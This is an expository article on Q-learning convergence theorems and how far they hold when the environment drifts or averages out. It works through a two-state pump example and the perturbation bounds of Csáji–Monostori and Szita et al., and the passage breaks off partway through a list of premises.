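# Convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning when the environment or the learner changes

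## How reinforcement learning works and what a convergence theorem promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. Nobody tells it which action was right, and an action that brings no reward now may lead to large rewards later. The field took most of its mathematics from dynamic programming, a family of planning methods that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, but those methods assume that the planner knows the rules of the environment in advance, and a reinforcement learning agent starts without them. Applications include inventory control, robotics, production scheduling and Atari games,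 which one program learned to play at a superhuman level.

A convergence theorem guarantees that a reinforcement learning agent will settle on a good answer if it runs for long enough. The best-known theorems date from the early 1990s and assume that the environment's rules never change and that the agent learns by the same formula from the first step to the last. Both assumptions are easy to overlook because they are built into the notation more than listed as premises, and both can fail in practice. Machines wear, customers react to what a program does, engineers retune programs while they run, and an agent with access to its own code could retune itself. How much of the guarantee still holds in those cases depends on how the proof for the fixed case works.

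### An environment with two states

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the possible next states. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

Take a pump that is either clean or clogged. At each step the agent runs it or washes it.

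| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | run | 1 | clean or clogged, probability ½ each |
| clean | wash | 0 | clean |
| clogged | run | 0.2 | clogged |
| clogged | wash | 0 | clean |

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, for instance "run when clean, wash when clogged". Comparing policies requires reducing an endless stream of rewards to a single number. The standard method is to multiply each reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and add up the results. Here γ is ½. The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state. The Q-function gives the same sum for each state and first action, with the agent following the policy afterwards.

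Let x be the value of the pump's clean state under the policy "run when clean, wash when clogged". Washing gives no reward and leads to the clean state one step later, so the clogged state is worth ½x. Running the clean pump gives a reward of 1 and leads to either state with equal probability, so x = 1 + ½(½x + ¼x), which gives x = 1.6. The clogged state is therefore worth 0.8. Always running the clogged pump, for a reward of 0.2 per step, would give a value of only 0.2/(1 − ½) = 0.4. Washing is better despite its lower immediate reward, and no policy achieves values higher than 1.6 and 0.8. The optimal Q-function, written Q\*, has four entries: 1.6 for running and 0.8 for washing when clean, and 0.6 for running and 0.8 for washing when clogged.

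That calculation started from a guess at the best policy. The Bellman operator removes the guess. It takes any estimate V of the value function and returns a new one by looking a single step ahead:

(BV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The optimal value function is the operator's fixed point, the one estimate it leaves unchanged. Applying the operator repeatedly, starting from an estimate of zero, gives the following for the pump.

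| Applications | Clean | Clogged | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The error at least halves each time because the discount factor is ½. In general, the Bellman operator is a contraction: it shrinks the distance between any two estimates to at most γ times its previous value, where distance is the largest difference in any state (the maximum norm). This holds because the old estimate enters the formula only as an average over next states, multiplied by γ, and neither averaging nor taking a maximum can widen the largest gap. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the operator has exactly one fixed point and that applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting estimate.

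The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error after k applications is at most γ^k/(1 − γ) if rewards are between 0 and 1 and the starting estimate is in the possible range. Bringing this bound below 0.01 takes 8 applications when the discount factor γ is 0.5 and 917 when it is 0.99.

An estimate is useful only for the policy it yields. The greedy policy picks, in each state, the action that looks best under the current estimate. If the value estimate is wrong by at most ε, the greedy policy loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in value, which is 2ε for the pump but 198ε at γ = 0.99. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) quotes a theorem from the textbook literature that the loss is exactly zero when ε is below some threshold, so a learner can have the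 right policy long before its estimates are accurate. When the pump is clogged, for example, washing is worth 0.8 and running 0.6, so any Q-table with errors below 0.1 ranks the two correctly.

### Q-learning

Applying the Bellman operator requires the probabilities in the table, and a reinforcement learner does not have them. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces the average over next states with the one next state that actually occurs. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and arriving in s′, it changes that one entry:

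Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The quantity r + γ max Q(s′, b) is the target. The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the new observation gets relative to the old estimate. The formula is an example of an update rule, which maps the learner's current parameters and newest data to its next parameters.

The pump starts clean, all four entries start at zero, and α is 1/(n + 1) at the nth visit to each state-action pair.

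The agent runs the pump, earns 1, and the pump clogs. Both entries for the clogged state are zero, so the target is 1. With α = ½, the entry for running the pump when it is clean rises from 0 to 0.5.

Now the agent washes. The reward is 0 and the next state is clean, where the better entry is 0.5. The target is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, and the entry for washing when clogged becomes 0.125. This estimate is positive even though washing has never earned a reward, because the update includes the estimated value of the clean state that follows.

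The agent runs the clean pump a second time, earns 1, and this time the pump stays clean. The target is 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.25. With α now ⅓, the entry moves from 0.5 to 0.75.

That last figure depended partly on chance. If the pump had clogged, the target would have been 1 + ½ × 0.125 = 1.0625 and the entry would have ended at 0.6875. A proof of convergence has to show that these chance effects average out and that the whole table converges to Q\*.

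### The classical theorem

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the first detailed proof. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, soon connected the result to the general theory of stochastic approximation, the study of iterative methods that work from noisy measurements. In their form, translated from costs into rewards, the theorem runs as follows. The Q-learning table converges to Q\* with probability 1 if

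- the environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions;
- the discount factor γ is below 1;
- the rewards have bounded variance;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- for each pair of state and action, the step sizes used at its visits add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum.

In a parallel analysis, Tsitsiklis noted that Watkins and Dayan had made the stronger assumption that the rewards themselves are bounded. Both papers also cover γ = 1 when every policy eventually reaches a terminal state that gives no further reward.

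The fourth premise follows from the fifth. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) point out in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that if the agent visited some pair only finitely many times, its step sizes, none of them above 1, could not add up to infinity. The fourth premise is still listed separately because it is the hardest to meet. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate and happens to run the clogged pump the first time it meets one. That entry rises to 0.1 while the entry for washing stays at zero. The agent then runs the clogged pump every time, its estimate rises slowly to 0.4, and it never learns that washing is worth 0.8. Watkins and Dayan conceded that the condition is strong but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one.

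The step-size condition rules out two failures. If step sizes shrink too fast, learning stops too early. With α = 1/(n + 1)² at the nth visit, the step sizes have a finite sum, and the starting value always keeps more than half the weight in the estimate: ¾ after one visit, ⅔ after two, and approaching ½ as visits continue. If step sizes do not shrink at all, the newest sample always carries the same weight and the estimate keeps fluctuating. For an average of independent samples with constant α, the variance of the estimate levels off at α/(2 − α) times the variance of one sample, or about 5 per cent for α = 0.1. Setting α = 1/(n + 1) avoids both problems.

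### Why the estimates settle

The proof has two parts, one for the pull toward Q\* and one for the noise. Belomestny and colleagues present it for a learner that samples every state-action pair at every step. If the learner samples one pair at a time, the same reasoning applies to each entry separately, with its own step sizes.

Each target is the sum of its expected value and a deviation. The expected value is what the Bellman operator would return for the current table. Since the operator leaves Q\* unchanged and contracts distances, the expected target differs from the true entry by at most γ times the largest error in the table. This step uses the premise that γ < 1. It also uses the definition of an MDP, because the expected target must depend only on the current state and action.

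The deviation arises because the update uses one observed next state instead of the average over possible next states. In the third update above, the two possible targets were 1.25 and 1.0625, so the deviation was plus or minus 0.09375. Given everything that happened before it, each deviation has mean zero (probabilists call such a sequence a martingale difference sequence). Each update adds its deviation, multiplied by the step size α, to the estimate. If each deviation has variance at most C, the accumulated variance is at most C times the sum of the squared step sizes, which is finite. A standard result on martingales then ensures that the total noise added after step n shrinks to zero as n grows. When rewards are bounded, C is easy to find because an estimate that starts in the range of possible values stays there. For the pump, that range is 0 to 2. Jaakkola and colleagues use a weaker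 assumption, which allows the variance to grow with the square of the largest error.

Together, the two parts imply that the largest error shrinks to zero. Let L be the lowest level that the largest error eventually stays below, give or take an arbitrarily small margin. After a late enough moment, each entry is a weighted average of its value at that moment and later expected targets, plus negligible noise. Those targets are off by at most γL plus the margin. The weight of the old value shrinks to zero because the step sizes add up to infinity, which requires that the entry be visited infinitely often. Since the table has finitely many entries, there is a moment after which every error is at most γL plus a small margin. This margin can be made arbitrarily small, so L ≤ γL. Because γ is below 1, L must be 0.

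Watkins and Dayan used a different proof, which shows more directly why the environment must stay the same. They treat each experience as a card in a deck, with the newest on top and a card holding the starting estimates at the bottom. To simulate an action in some state, a player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability α. On heads, the player replays the card by collecting its reward, moving to its next state, and continuing with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. This card game is itself an MDP, and its optimal Q-function is exactly the learner's current table. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and probabilities approach those of the real environment, so its Q-function approaches Q\*. If someone replaced the pump halfway through, the deck would mix cards from two pumps, and the game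 would no longer be built from a single environment.

There is little reason to doubt the result itself. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) checked a version of it in the proof-checking language Lean 4. Such checks are worthwhile because published proofs can be wrong, and Zhang recounts that an erratum had to withdraw a main result of a peer-reviewed convergence paper. The checked version covers a learner that learns from a single unbroken run, and its premises are more specific than the classical ones. The agent chooses its actions by one fixed policy, under which every state-action pair can be reached from every other and the visits do not follow a fixed cycle. The step size at time t is (t + 2)^−ν, with ν between ⅔ and 1; the lower limit comes from the proof technique. Zhang describes Q-learning with a changing behaviour policy as a harder case that would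 need major changes to the Lean framework.

### Three kinds of guarantee

The classical theorem gives almost sure convergence, which means that with probability 1 the estimates approach a single limit, here Q\*. When its assumptions do not hold, researchers usually prove one of two other guarantees.

Convergence to a neighbourhood means that, with probability 1, the estimates eventually come within a stated distance κ of the target and stay there. Csáji and Monostori call this κ-approximation and use it for environments whose small changes never stop. Almost sure convergence is the special case in which this holds for every positive κ. A smaller κ gives a stronger guarantee. For the pump, κ below 0.1 still ensures the optimal policy, but κ = 2 guarantees nothing because all values already lie between 0 and 2.

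A regret bound concerns the learner's rewards rather than its estimates. Regret is the total reward the learner loses over T steps compared with an agent that follows an optimal policy from the start. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step goes to zero. For drifting environments, researchers use dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each moment.

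Neither almost sure convergence nor low regret implies the other. If the pump agent chooses between running and washing by a coin toss at every step, forever, all premises of the theorem hold and its table converges to Q\*, but its behaviour never improves. In the long run it earns about 0.37 per step while the optimal policy earns about 0.67, so its regret grows by about 0.3 per step. Conversely, an agent can have low regret while its table remains badly wrong about actions it has almost stopped taking.

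### What the theorem leaves open

The most obvious omission is speed. An agent can meet the "infinitely often" condition for an action by trying it only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which is ten times in the first billion steps. Results on speed need further assumptions. If the learner can request a sample from any state-action pair, Belomestny and colleagues report that the number of samples Q-learning needs for accuracy ε grows like SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), up to logarithmic factors, for S states and A actions. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies that figure by 10,000. The best possible methods have (1 − γ)³ in place of (1 − γ)⁴. If the learner has only a single run, the number of samples depends on the share of time spent on the rarest pair instead of on SA, and a second term depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades.

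*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) gives a rate for the more realistic case where the agent's behaviour changes along with its estimates. The agent acts at random with a small probability and otherwise favours actions with higher estimates. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the expected squared error of the table falls at best like (log t)/t.

The theorem also concerns only the limit, so it is compatible with any finite stretch of disastrous behaviour. It requires endless exploration, which means the agent must keep taking actions that it has every reason to think are bad. This requirement also means that the theorem does not apply to a single run in which the agent makes an irreversible mistake. If the pump had a third state, burnt out, that it could never leave, an agent that reached it could never again try washing a clogged pump, and the premise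 would fail. Watkins and Dayan's version avoids this problem only because it lets each episode of experience start in a new state, which here would amount to replacing the burnt-out pump.

### Beyond tables

All of this applies to a learner that stores a separate number for every pair of state and action. Real problems have too many states for that, so the learner uses function approximation, computing its estimates from a formula with a limited number of adjustable weights. Watkins and Dayan already warned that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when it uses function approximation.

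Hanna's lectures at the University of Wisconsin–Madison use an example with one weight w and two states, whose estimated values are w and 2w. The first state leads to the second, and the reward is zero, so the correct value of w is 0. With w = 10, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, an update at the first state has a target of 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, and w rises to 10.98. Each such update multiplies w by 1.098, so after a hundred of them w is near 115,000. The environment has not changed, but the update is no longer a contraction, because raising w by 1 raises the estimate by 1 and the target by 1.98.

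Whether w explodes depends on which states the learner updates. Suppose the second state leads to an end worth nothing, so that an update there multiplies w by 0.6. If the learner updated both states equally often, as it would when learning from its own complete runs, w would shrink to zero. The explosion requires data from a different distribution. Singh et al. call a method off-policy if it may update its estimates on the basis of actions other than those the agent executes. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* use the name "deadly triad" for the combination of function approximation, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and off-policy learning. Any two of these are safe together, but all three can send the weights to infinity, even when the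 formula is linear and both the policy the agent follows and the policy it evaluates stay fixed.

Some weaker guarantees still hold. Sarsa(0) is an on-policy relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action actually taken next. Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that its weights may oscillate but cannot diverge. Liu and colleagues, building on a 2024 result by Sean Meyn, showed that linear Q-learning also stays bounded if the agent explores in a particular way, and they gave the rate at which its weights reach a bounded set. The bounded region need not lie near a good answer in either case, so both results are weaker than convergence to a neighbourhood of Q\*.

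### Two constants

Even the table-based theorem rests on two assumptions not in its list of premises. The first is that the environment is stationary, meaning that its probabilities and rewards do not change, which is why the symbols P and r carry no time index. Otherwise, the accumulated samples would have no single average to approach, and the contraction would pull toward a different point at each step. Csáji and Monostori observed in 2008 that most reinforcement learning algorithms of this family assume stationarity. The second assumption is that the update rule is constant. The step sizes may shrink on a schedule that satisfies the theorem's condition, but the formula that turns an observation into a new estimate is the same at every step.

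A self-modifying agent is one whose actions can change its own policy, update rule, representation, goal or criterion for accepting changes. The pump agent's actions change the pump and, through a fixed formula, four numbers in a table. A self-modifying agent could take an action that replaces the formula itself.

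## Environments that stay close to a fixed one

The mildest form of non-stationarity is an environment that can change at every step but stays near one fixed model, the base MDP. Szita, Takács and Lörincz (2002) proved in *ε-MDPs* that Q-learning still finds a nearly optimal value function in such an environment, with an error proportional to the size of the changes.

Write P for the transition probabilities of the base MDP and Pₜ for those in force at step t. In the basic definition, which Szita and colleagues took over from work of 1998, the environment is an ε-MDP if

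Σ | P(s′ | s, a) − Pₜ(s′ | s, a) | ≤ ε

for every state, action and step, where the sum runs over next states s′. Suppose the pump's chance of clogging wanders between 0.48 and 0.52 instead of staying at ½. Each of the two next-state probabilities is then off by at most 0.02, so ε is 0.04. The wandering may be periodic or erratic, and it need never stop. In a more general version, Szita and colleagues require the distance to be small only in the limit.

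Csáji and Monostori added changing rewards. For any margin, however small, the transition probabilities in their (ε, δ)-MDP eventually stay within ε plus that margin of the base MDP's, and the rewards within δ plus that margin. Earlier deviations can be any size. The definition needs δ because changes in transitions can't reproduce the effects of changes in rewards. For example, if every reward is zero, the value function is zero whatever the transitions are. Csáji and Monostori were motivated by factory scheduling, where worker fatigue and material quality affect how long a job takes but rarely appear in the model.

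Szita and colleagues studied variation that comes from within the learning system. In their method, event-learning, the learner chooses a desired next state and a lower-level controller tries to reach it. The controller sometimes fails to reach it, and because the controller also adapts, its errors change over time. They tested the method on a simulated two-segment pendulum, but the simulations did not meet the time-discretization requirements of their theorems.

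In all of these models, the learner's target is Q\* of the base MDP. The MDP in force at step t has its own optimal Q-function, Qₜ\*, which gives the value of acting well if the rules of step t lasted forever. Neither function gives exactly the value of acting well in the changing environment. If the changes are small, the difference is small too, and the first task is to determine how small. An environment that drifts away from every base MDP needs other methods.

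### How far the right answer moves

Most of the bounds come from one inequality. Take two operators that both contract distances by the factor γ, and suppose they disagree by at most η when applied to the fixed point of the second. Let D be the distance between their fixed points. By the triangle inequality, D is at most γD from the contraction plus η from the disagreement, so D ≤ η/(1 − γ). *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (Zuyuan Zhang, 2026) uses the same stability of fixed points to track an operator that changes from step to step.

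If only the rewards change, by at most δ, the two Bellman operators differ by at most δ. If only the transitions change, the average over next states moves by at most ε times the largest value, which is at most R/(1 − γ) when no reward exceeds R in size. The operators multiply this average by γ, so they differ by at most γεR/(1 − γ). The table lists the resulting bounds, which Csáji and Monostori proved for both the value function and the Q-function.

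| What changes | Largest shift in the optimal values | With γ = 0.9 and R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| rewards, by up to δ | δ/(1 − γ) | 10δ |
| transition probabilities, by up to ε | γRε/(1 − γ)² | 90ε |
| discount factor, from γ₁ up to γ₂ | R(γ₂ − γ₁)/((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) | 1.1 for a rise to 0.91 |

The second row improves on an older bound that multiplied the largest change in any single probability by the number of states. If one action in one state of a 1,000-state MDP used to lead to state 1 and now leads to state 2, the new bound is 500 times smaller than the old one.

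These are worst cases. If the pump's chance of clogging rises from 0.5 to 0.6, ε is 0.2 and the bound allows a shift of 0.4, but the value of the clean state falls only from 1.6 to about 1.54.

The dependence in the first two rows is Lipschitz, meaning the shift is at most a constant times the change that caused it. The third row has no such constant. For example, an environment with one state and one action that earns 1 per step has value 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the value from 10 to 100. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 is a change one tenth as large, but it adds 900. If γ stays below some fixed γ₀ < 1, the constant R/(1 − γ₀)² works, but it grows without limit as γ₀ approaches 1.

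Csáji and Monostori left the discount factor fixed in their model because a change in it is equivalent to a change in rewards. An MDP with discount factor γ₂ has the same optimal values as one with discount factor γ₁ and the rewards

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ₂ − γ₁) Σ P(s′ | s, a) V₂\*(s′),

where V₂\* is the optimal value function under γ₂. In the one-state example, moving from 0.9 to 0.99 is the same as keeping 0.9 and raising the reward from 1 to 10. The sensitivity to the discount factor has not gone away: a δ of 9 has absorbed it.

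The transition bound is also looser than it has to be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compared the value of one policy in two environments with rewards between 0 and 1. The older proofs add a fresh error at every step, as if the same share of probability could go astray again and again. When ε is larger than 1 − γ, this soon adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead tracked the share that the two environments still have in common after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε/2)^t. Their bound is

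1/(1 − γ) − (1 − δ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

The new bound also applies to optimal values, because both optima are maxima over the same policies. With γ = 0.999 and ε = δ = 0.01, the standard lemma allows a shift of 5,005, although no value can exceed 1,000, and the new bound allows 835. No smaller bound is possible. If one machine earns 1 at every step forever, and another earns 1 − δ per step but breaks permanently with probability ε/2 at each step, their values differ by exactly the new bound. At γ = 0.999, a one per cent change in the environment can therefore remove most of the value.

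### A theorem for a moving fixed point

Knowing how far Qₜ\* can be from Q\* does not settle what a learner does when it chases a different Qₜ\* at each step. Csáji and Monostori answered this for a broad class of update rules,

Vₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − αₜ(x)) Vₜ(x) + αₜ(x) [ (KₜVₜ)(x) + Wₜ(x) ],

where x is a table entry, αₜ the step size, Wₜ noise, and Kₜ an operator that may be different at every step. They assume that

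- the noise has mean zero given the past, and its variance stays below a constant;
- the step sizes for each entry meet the condition of the classical theorem;
- every Kₜ is a contraction in the maximum norm, with a factor βₜ < 1, and the limit superior β of these factors is also below 1.

Let Vₜ\* be the fixed point of Kₜ. Pick any target V\*, and let ϱ be the distance within which the moving fixed points eventually stay from it. Then, with probability 1, the estimates end up within

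κ = 4ϱ/(1 − β)

of V\*, again up to an arbitrarily small margin. The fixed points themselves never have to settle. The requirement on β prevents the contractions from weakening toward no contraction at all, and the shared norm matters because maps that contract in different norms can be unstable in combination.

The proof first removes the feedback by considering a second learner that has the same step sizes and noise but computes every target from V\* instead of from its own estimates. Since V\* is within ϱ of Vₜ\*, applying the operator Kₜ to V\* gives a result within βϱ of Vₜ\*, which is itself within ϱ of V\*. Each expected target therefore differs from V\* by at most (1 + β)ϱ, which is less than 2ϱ. The second learner only averages these targets, and the noise cancels as in the classical theorem, so its estimates end within 2ϱ of V\*.

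The second step compares the real learner with the imaginary one. Let d be the largest gap between their estimates in the long run. The imaginary learner's estimates are within 2ϱ of V\*, so the real learner's are within d + 2ϱ. The two learners' targets therefore differ by at most β(d + 2ϱ). This implies d ≤ β(d + 2ϱ), so d ≤ 2βϱ/(1 − β). Adding the imaginary learner's error of 2ϱ bounds the real learner's error by 2ϱ/(1 − β).

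That is half the published figure. Csáji and Monostori have a factor of 4 because they took their second step from a general theorem by Szita and colleagues, which bounds the gap more loosely. The first step of their printed proof also has a slip, bounding the imaginary learner's estimates by the largest entry of V\* plus 2ϱ when the argument needs the entry for the state in question. The inequality above gives the correct bound, so the theorem still holds.

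If ϱ is zero, the radius is zero, and the estimates converge almost surely even though the operators differed throughout. This covers environments whose disturbances die out. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) contains a result of this kind, in which Q-learning converges to Q\* with probability 1 when the errors in rewards and transitions decay appropriately.

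### The radius for Q-learning

For Q-learning, Kₜ is the Bellman operator of the MDP in force at step t, written for Q-functions. It contracts by γ, and its fixed point is Qₜ\*. The first two rows of the table bound the distance between Qₜ\* and Q\*:

ϱ ≤ γRε/(1 − γ)² + δ/(1 − γ).

Inserting this into the theorem, with β = γ, shows that the Q-table ends within 4ϱ/(1 − γ) of Q\*.

Let γ be 0.9, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let both ε and δ be 0.01. The transitions contribute 0.9 to ϱ and the rewards 0.1, so ϱ is at most 1 and the radius is 40. Every value lies between 0 and 10, so even a table of random numbers from that range would meet the guarantee. Replacing the factor 4 by 2 lowers the radius to 20, which still rules out no such table. If ε and δ are 0.0001, the published radius is 0.4, which restricts the table but still restricts the policy very little. A policy that picks the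 highest entry of a Q-table can lose up to 2/(1 − γ) = 20 times the error in the table, or 8 out of a possible 10. For example, suppose a single state has two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0.2 and lead back to it. Their true entries are 10 and 9.2, so errors of 0.4 can make them tie, and an agent that then always takes the worse action gets a value of 2 instead of 10.

The earlier bound is much smaller. For changes in transitions alone, Szita and colleagues proved a radius of

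2γMε/(1 − γ),

where M is the difference between the largest and the smallest entry of Q\*. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and M at its maximum of 10, this is 1.8. The 2008 formula with δ = 0 gives 36. The comparison is fair, because both papers measure a change in transitions in the same way: they sum the absolute differences over next states and take the worst state-action pair.

The factor of 20 comes from a difference between the two proofs. Csáji and Monostori first work out how far the fixed point moves, which introduces one division by 1 − γ, and then apply a theorem that divides by 1 − γ again. Szita and colleagues skip the first step. They draw the next state from the base MDP and the current one jointly, so that the two draws almost always agree. A disagreement changes the target by at most γM and happens with probability at most ε, so the expected target is off by at most γMε. Their result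 is still loose, because the sum in their lemma on near-identical distributions is actually at most ε/2, and the factor of 2 in the radius is the same overestimate as before. Correcting both reduces 1.8 to 0.45.

For the pump, the bound published in 2002 is small enough to guarantee the right policy. Here γ is ½ and the entries of Q\* range from 0.6 to 1.6, so M is 1. The chance of clogging stays between 0.48 and 0.52, so ε is 0.04 and the radius is 0.08. Any table with errors below 0.1 ranks the actions correctly, so the learner ends with the right policy and keeps it, even though the pump never stops changing. The 2008 formula gives a radius of 0.64, which is too large to support any conclusion about the policy.

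The direct argument also works when the rewards change. Suppose the table held Q\*. With ε = δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the rewards would add an error of at most 0.01 to the expected target, and the transitions would add at most 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09, for a total of at most 0.1. The classical proof's inequality for the long-run error, L ≤ γL, then becomes L ≤ γL + 0.1, so L is at most 1. The earlier radius of 40 was much larger because the method used to prove it was loose.

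Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, proved a finite-time version. They were studying learners that pool experience from neighbouring states, which biases every update, but their theorem applies to any bounded bias. It gives the same radius of 1 here, plus a remainder that can be made arbitrarily small by running the learner longer. The theorem assumes that every entry is updated in every round and that the step size is 10/(10 + t) when γ is 0.9. For a table of four entries, with their bound of 20 on the noise, the theorem guarantees coming within 2 of Q\* with 95 per cent confidence only after about 44 billion rounds.

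Bias can also come from an imperfect approximation of the value function, and the mathematics is much the same. *Asynchronous stochastic approximations with asymptotically biased errors and deep multi-agent learning* (2018) shows that learning remains stable when such errors stay bounded, even if they do not shrink, and that a form of value iteration then converges to a fixed point of a perturbed Bellman operator. Csáji and Monostori extended their theorem to function approximation, on the condition that fitting the formula to new targets never widens the largest gap between two estimates. The example with estimated values w and 2w violates this kind of condition.

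### What happened in simulations

Csáji and Monostori tested whether a program should keep its old value function after the environment changes or start again. They used Q-learning to schedule a few dozen jobs on 20 machines, and at step 100 they broke a machine, added one, or added or cancelled a job. Over a hundred random samples, continuing from the old values was much more efficient than starting from scratch. The perturbation bounds are consistent with this result, since a small change in the environment leaves the old values close to the new ones, but they are far too loose to predict the speed of recovery.

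In a second experiment, the environment changed at every step. A Sarsa agent had to cross a 10 × 10 grid with ten mines. The reward was −5 for each move, −100 for hitting a mine and +100 for reaching the goal. Csáji and Monostori averaged the total reward per episode over 1,000 random grids with 10,000 episodes each. The average was 55.5 when nothing varied, 42.7 when the rewards could vary by up to 50, and 16.7 when the environment could move the agent to a random neighbouring square with a probability that varied between 0 and ½.

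They concluded that changes in transitions do more harm than changes in rewards. The factor of 90 against 10 in the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the changes in transitions also made the grid harder to cross. A probability that varies between 0 and ½ averages about ¼, so even an agent that knew everything would have earned less. The figures do not separate that loss from the loss due to imperfect learning.

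### Two contractions that push the estimate outward

It is tempting to think that an estimate pulled now toward one fixed point and now toward another must end up somewhere between them. Csáji and Monostori constructed a counterexample with two maps on the number line:

k₁(v) = 1 + 0.9 × | v − 1 |

k₂(v) = −1 − 0.9 × | v + 1 |

The map k₁ has its fixed point at 1 and k₂ has its fixed point at −1, and both contract distances by a factor of 0.9. But k₁ always places its result to the right of 1, and k₂ always to the left of −1. An estimate on the other side of the fixed point therefore jumps over it and lands almost as far away. Starting from 0 and applying the two maps in turn gives 1.9, −3.61, 5.15, −6.53 and so on. Each step brings the estimate closer to the fixed point of the map in use but further from 0.

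The swings do not grow for ever. Let d be the distance from the estimate to the nearer fixed point. The other fixed point is at most d + 2 away, so whichever map comes next, the new distance is at most 0.9(d + 2). If d is above 18, this is less than d. The estimate ends up swinging between values near 19 and −19, which is exactly the distance of 18 that the argument allows. (Csáji and Monostori's own estimate, a little looser, is 36.)

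The example depends on overshooting and on full steps, in which the new value entirely replaces the old one. Csáji and Monostori also alternated between maps that move the estimate straight toward their fixed points. With a shrinking step size, the estimate stayed close to those fixed points even with noise.

Alternating between Bellman operators can also push estimates outside the range of the operators' fixed points. For example, an agent might move between two states, A and B, at every step, receiving a reward of 1 in A on odd steps and in B on even steps, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the fixed point for the odd rules is 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B, and the even rules reverse these values. Applying the two operators in turn, with full steps, drives the estimates toward 10 for one state and 0 for the other. The base MDP, which has the average reward of ½ in both states, gives each state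 a value of 5. The error is therefore 5, which equals the direct bound δ/(1 − γ) for δ = ½. The estimates of 10 and 0 are nevertheless correct for the changing environment, because an agent in A on an odd step will receive 1 at every step from then on, which is worth 10, while an agent in B on an odd step will never receive a reward.

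## Environments whose changes average out

Some environments change by large amounts at every step but still have stable long-run statistics. Bounds that grow with the size of the changes are not useful for these environments. Q-learning can still converge to a single table, because each entry is a running average of targets, and that average converges if the conditions that produce the targets recur in stable proportions. The limit is the optimal Q-function of an averaged MDP, which may not resemble the real problem. Its rewards and transition probabilities are the long-run averages that the learner encounters at each state-action pair.

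### A clock the learner cannot see

For example, suppose a learner explores two arms, A and B, by tossing a fair coin at every step. Arm A gives a reward of 1 on even steps and 0 on odd steps, and arm B does the reverse. The learner observes no state, so its table has two entries, one for each arm.

Half of the learner's pulls of A fall on even steps, so A gives an average reward of 0.5, and so does B. In the averaged problem both arms always give 0.5, and both table entries converge to 0.5/(1 − γ), or 5 for γ = 0.9. These values are accurate for a learner that keeps ignoring the clock, because always pulling A, always pulling B and tossing a coin all earn 0.5 per step. An agent that alternates arms in time with the clock earns 1 per step, for a discounted return of 10. The learner therefore converges but earns only half the available reward, and this shortfall can't be detected from its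 table.

The loss can be larger. If a hundred arms give a reward of 1 in rotation, a learner that ignores the clock averages 0.01 per step, when 1 is possible. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) studies agents that treat incomplete observations as if they were states. It shows that the best policy overall can be arbitrarily better than the best fixed, deterministic policy based on such observations.

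The limit also depends on how the learner explores. If it chooses A with probability 0.9 on even steps and 0.1 on odd ones, each arm gives an average reward of 0.9 when pulled. Both entries then converge to 9, although a learner that later pulls only one arm, whichever it is, averages 0.5 per step. In an ordinary MDP, any policy that keeps trying every action in every state leads to the same Q\*. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) attributes the dependence on exploration to states that leave out relevant history.

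### Convergence without the Markov property

A process is non-Markovian if the next state and reward depend on more than the current state and action. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, proved convergence for a broad class of such processes. With finitely many states and actions and γ < 1, they assume that

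- the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often and uses the step size 1/(n + 1) at the nth visit;
- for each pair, the average of the rewards received there converges to some number r̄(s, a);
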